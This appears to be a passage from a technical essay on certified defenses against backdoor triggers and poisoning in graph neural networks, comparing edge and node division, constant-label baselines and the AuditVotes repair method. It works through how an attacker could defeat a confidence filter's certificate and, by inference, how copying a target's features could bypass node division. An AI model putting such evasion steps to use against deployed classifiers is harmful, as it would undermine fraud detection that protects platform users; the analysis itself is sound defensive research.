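The requirements are even stricter when the votes are not unanimous. If only 80% of the votes agree, edge division needs about 260 subgraphs, and node division needs about 45 when the trigger also edits features. Random subsampling could keep only eight pairs, about four of them edges, no matter how many votes the defender counts.

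These numbers cover only the trigger in the test graph. To also withstand the 49 poisoned training graphs, a version of PECAN for graphs would need 99 classifiers with 27 subgraphs each, or 2,673 votes.

### Fewer votes, but no more edges in each

Edge division needs T(T−1) + 1 unanimous votes to withstand a trigger of T nodes, and node division needs 2T + 1, so the requirement grows quadratically with trigger size for edge division but only linearly for node division. The next table compares the two for the average Twitter graph, with node division also covering edited features.

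| Trigger | Votes, edge division | Edges per vote | Votes, node division | Accounts per vote | Edges per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes | 21 | 49 | 11 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 8 nodes | 57 | 18 | 17 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 13 nodes | 157 | 6.5 | 27 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 19 nodes | 343 | 3.0 | 39 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Dividing the nodes instead of the edges saves computation because it requires fewer subgraphs as the trigger grows, which matters especially for a defense like PGNNCert that trains a model for every subgraph. But it does not give the base classifier more edges per subgraph. If the defender divides the edges into S subgraphs, each holds 1/S of the edges, and S grows with the square of the trigger size. If the defender divides the nodes, S grows only in proportion to the trigger size, but each subgraph holds 1/S² of the edges. With either method, the number of edges per subgraph is roughly inversely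 proportional to the square of the trigger size.

A node-divided subgraph is a small piece of the network at its usual density, whereas an edge-divided one keeps all the nodes but few of the edges. Either could be easier to classify, and neither Xia and colleagues nor Li and Wang tested the Twitter graphs.

Larger graphs help only if the trigger does not grow with them. In a network of 500 accounts, 27 subgraphs would hold about 18 accounts each, which may be enough to recognise a pattern. But Zhang and colleagues set the trigger at 20% of the average graph size. At that ratio, node division needs about 0.4 subgraphs per node, so each subgraph holds about 2.5 nodes regardless of the graph's size.

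### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that gives every graph the same fixed label is certified against triggers of any size, even if the training data is poisoned, because its predictions never change. Its certified accuracy is the share of test graphs with that label, so the most common label gives the highest score. On Zhang and colleagues' test sets, that score would be 50% on Twitter (249 of 494 graphs), 50% on Bitcoin and 48% on COLLAB (794 of 1,660).

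A classifier that always predicts the largest class is useless, but its accuracy is the minimum a defense should certify. A defense that scores lower at some attack size guarantees fewer correct answers than a rule that ignores its input. The papers in the next table do not report this baseline. The shares of the largest class are approximate and mostly come from the full datasets, because test splits differ between papers.

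| Dataset | Largest class | Defense | Attack covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 67% | Edge division, 30 subgraphs | 1 edge | 92% |
| MUTAG | 67% | Edge division, subgraphs scaled to graph size | 5 edges | 54% |
| MUTAG | 67% | Node division, Xia and colleagues | 1 node and its edges | 59% |
| MUTAG | 66% | Random noise | 1 pair in each graph, 10 poisoned | 71% |
| MUTAG | 66% | Random noise | 10 pairs in each graph, 5 poisoned | 55% |
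| PROTEINS | 60% | PGNNCert, edge-centred | 5 edges | 52% |
| DD | 59% | PGNNCert, edge-centred | 5 edges | 58% |
| BITCOIN | 50% | Edge and feature division, 50 subgraphs | 13 changes | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | PGNNCert, node-centred | 3 changes | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | PGNNCert, node-centred | 5 changes | 11% |

On MUTAG, the defenses beat the baseline when the attacker changes one edge or pair per graph, and fall below it in the other three tests. The 54% comes from a variant in which Xia and colleagues set the number of subgraphs to 0.3 times the number of nodes. That figure is inconsistent with the setting, because an average molecule of 18 atoms would get only five subgraphs, which can certify at most two changes. Even if the figure is correct, it is below the baseline.

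PGNNCert falls below the baseline on both DD and PROTEINS at five changed edges, fewer than the six node pairs a four-node trigger can change in a single graph. The BITCOIN result is above the baseline, but many of the 50 subgraphs in that dataset are blank. On CIFAR-10, PGNNCert is far above the baseline at three changes and barely above it at five.

Comparing certified accuracy with the accuracy of a constant prediction can also reveal a weak result on a dataset with many classes. ENZYMES has six equally common classes, so a constant prediction is right about 17% of the time. When Xia and colleagues divided both edges and features on this dataset, the scale of their certified accuracy chart ended at 14%, below the accuracy of a constant prediction.

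Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would expose the problem. A model that labels every network "fake" would score 100% on fake accounts and zero on genuine ones. A platform needs both numbers to know what share of fraudsters the defense is sure to catch and what share of honest users it is sure to leave alone.

### Repairing the graph before each vote

Most of the voting defenses try to recover accuracy by training the base classifier on thinned or divided graphs. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, go further and repair each partial graph before the base classifier labels it. Their method is for node classification and works with several existing certificates:

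1. Give every pair of nodes a score for how likely it is to be connected, based only on the two nodes' features.
2. Before each vote, delete the existing edges with the lowest scores and add missing edges with the highest. The stronger the noise or the finer the division, the more edges change.
3. Optionally, discard votes in which the base classifier has low confidence.

The best-performing score, called SimAug, is

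S(u, v) = (1/m) Σ cos(w_q ∘ x_u, w_q ∘ x_v), summed over q = 1, …, m.

Here x_u and x_v are the nodes' features, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and each w_q is a trained set of weights that sets how much each feature counts. Training raises the scores of node pairs connected in the training graph and lowers the scores of unconnected pairs.

With edge division, the defender skips the deletions. Each of 20 subgraphs holds about 5% of the edges, so the repair adds about as many edges as the missing 95%. The certificate remains valid because it holds for any base classifier, and the repair becomes part of that classifier. An attacker who changes one edge still alters only one subgraph, as long as the features do not depend on the edges.

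The next table shows certified accuracy on Cora-ML, a citation graph, with 20 subgraphs. The first row is ordinary accuracy without an attack.

| Changed edges | GNNCert | GNNCert with SimAug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| 7 | 65.1% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 6.9% |

SimAug raises certified accuracy by about nine percentage points for up to seven changed edges, enough to cover every pair among four nodes. It can't raise the limit of ten changes, which is the most that a unanimous vote of 20 subgraphs can certify. Hardly any nodes reach that limit, with or without SimAug.

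The gain was much smaller on the network of 2.4 million Amazon products. With 100 subgraphs and a simpler similarity score, certified accuracy against 30 changed edges rose from 83.0% to 83.6%. The repair added less than 6% to the total running time.

### How much of the gain comes from the edges

Lai and colleagues report far larger gains for Bojchevski and colleagues' random noise. On Cora-ML, SimAug raised certified accuracy against 20 added edges from 14.0% to 71.2%, an improvement of more than 400%. But without SimAug, certified accuracy was 14.0% at every attack size, including zero, and on Citeseer it was 14.7% throughout. A classifier that gave every node the same label would produce this pattern, so the comparison is probably with a model that had stopped working.

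A fairer test used milder noise, designed to certify against edge deletions. Without SimAug, the method had a clean accuracy of 78.1%. SimAug raised certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 48.8% to 61.4%.

The stronger noise connects 20% of all unconnected pairs of nodes and deletes 60% of the real edges. On Cora-ML, that adds about 789,000 false edges and leaves about 3,200 real ones, so the repaired graph must come almost entirely from the node features. By the paper's measure, 85% of edges join nodes of the same class in the original graph, 17% after the noise, and 92% after the repair.

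On PubMed, certified accuracy with SimAug was 80.0% for every number of added edges from zero to 20, so the predictions apparently depend little on the edges in the input. The right comparison would be a network that uses only the features, as in Gosch and colleagues' test of PGNNCert. Lai and colleagues mention such a network but do not list its accuracy beside their own.

The optional filter has a more serious problem. Its proof wrongly assumes that an attack cannot change the mix of votes that pass the filter. Suppose the noise connects Dan and Eve in 200 of 1,000 copies of a graph. The filter keeps all 200, which vote "genuine", and 320 of the other 800, which vote "fake". "Fake" then has 62% of the remaining votes, more than the 57% the theorem requires to certify against one changed pair at the noise level in the earlier Dan and Eve example.

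The attacker now connects Dan and Eve, and the edge appears in 300 copies. The filter keeps all 300 and 40% of the other 700, so "genuine" wins by 300 votes to 280 and the label changes despite the certificate. On Cora-ML, the filter raised SimAug's certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 61.4% to 66.7%, but the proof does not support that gain. The results for SimAug alone do not depend on the filter.

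### What the repair means for triggers

Lai and colleagues tested AuditVotes against two attacks that change up to five edges for each of 30 target nodes after training, but not against backdoors or poisoned training data. Under Nettack, one of the two attacks, the repaired voting classifier kept 83.3% accuracy on Citeseer, while the best ordinary GNN in the comparison fell to 18.0%.

The certificate for edge division would still cover triggers that only rewire existing nodes. The defender needs node division against attached nodes, because it lets a fake account send messages to Ada in only one subgraph. The repair could undo that protection if it connects similar nodes in every subgraph. An attacker could then give the fake account Ada's features, which would link it to her in all the subgraphs and could let it change every vote.

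Lai and colleagues suggest that node division can defend against edited features by masking the malicious ones. This works only if the repair also ignores the masked nodes, which the precomputed scores do not ensure. This gap is inferred from how the two methods work, and no published attack has exploited it.

The Twitter graphs would also be difficult, because their only node feature is an account's number of connections, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair contributes less when node features are uninformative. If the defender calculated the scores from the complete network, one new edge would change two accounts' features and could alter the repairs in every subgraph. Calculating the scores separately within each subgraph would preserve the certificate, but with 157 subgraphs, the repair would have to reconstruct a network of about a thousand edges from six or seven of them.
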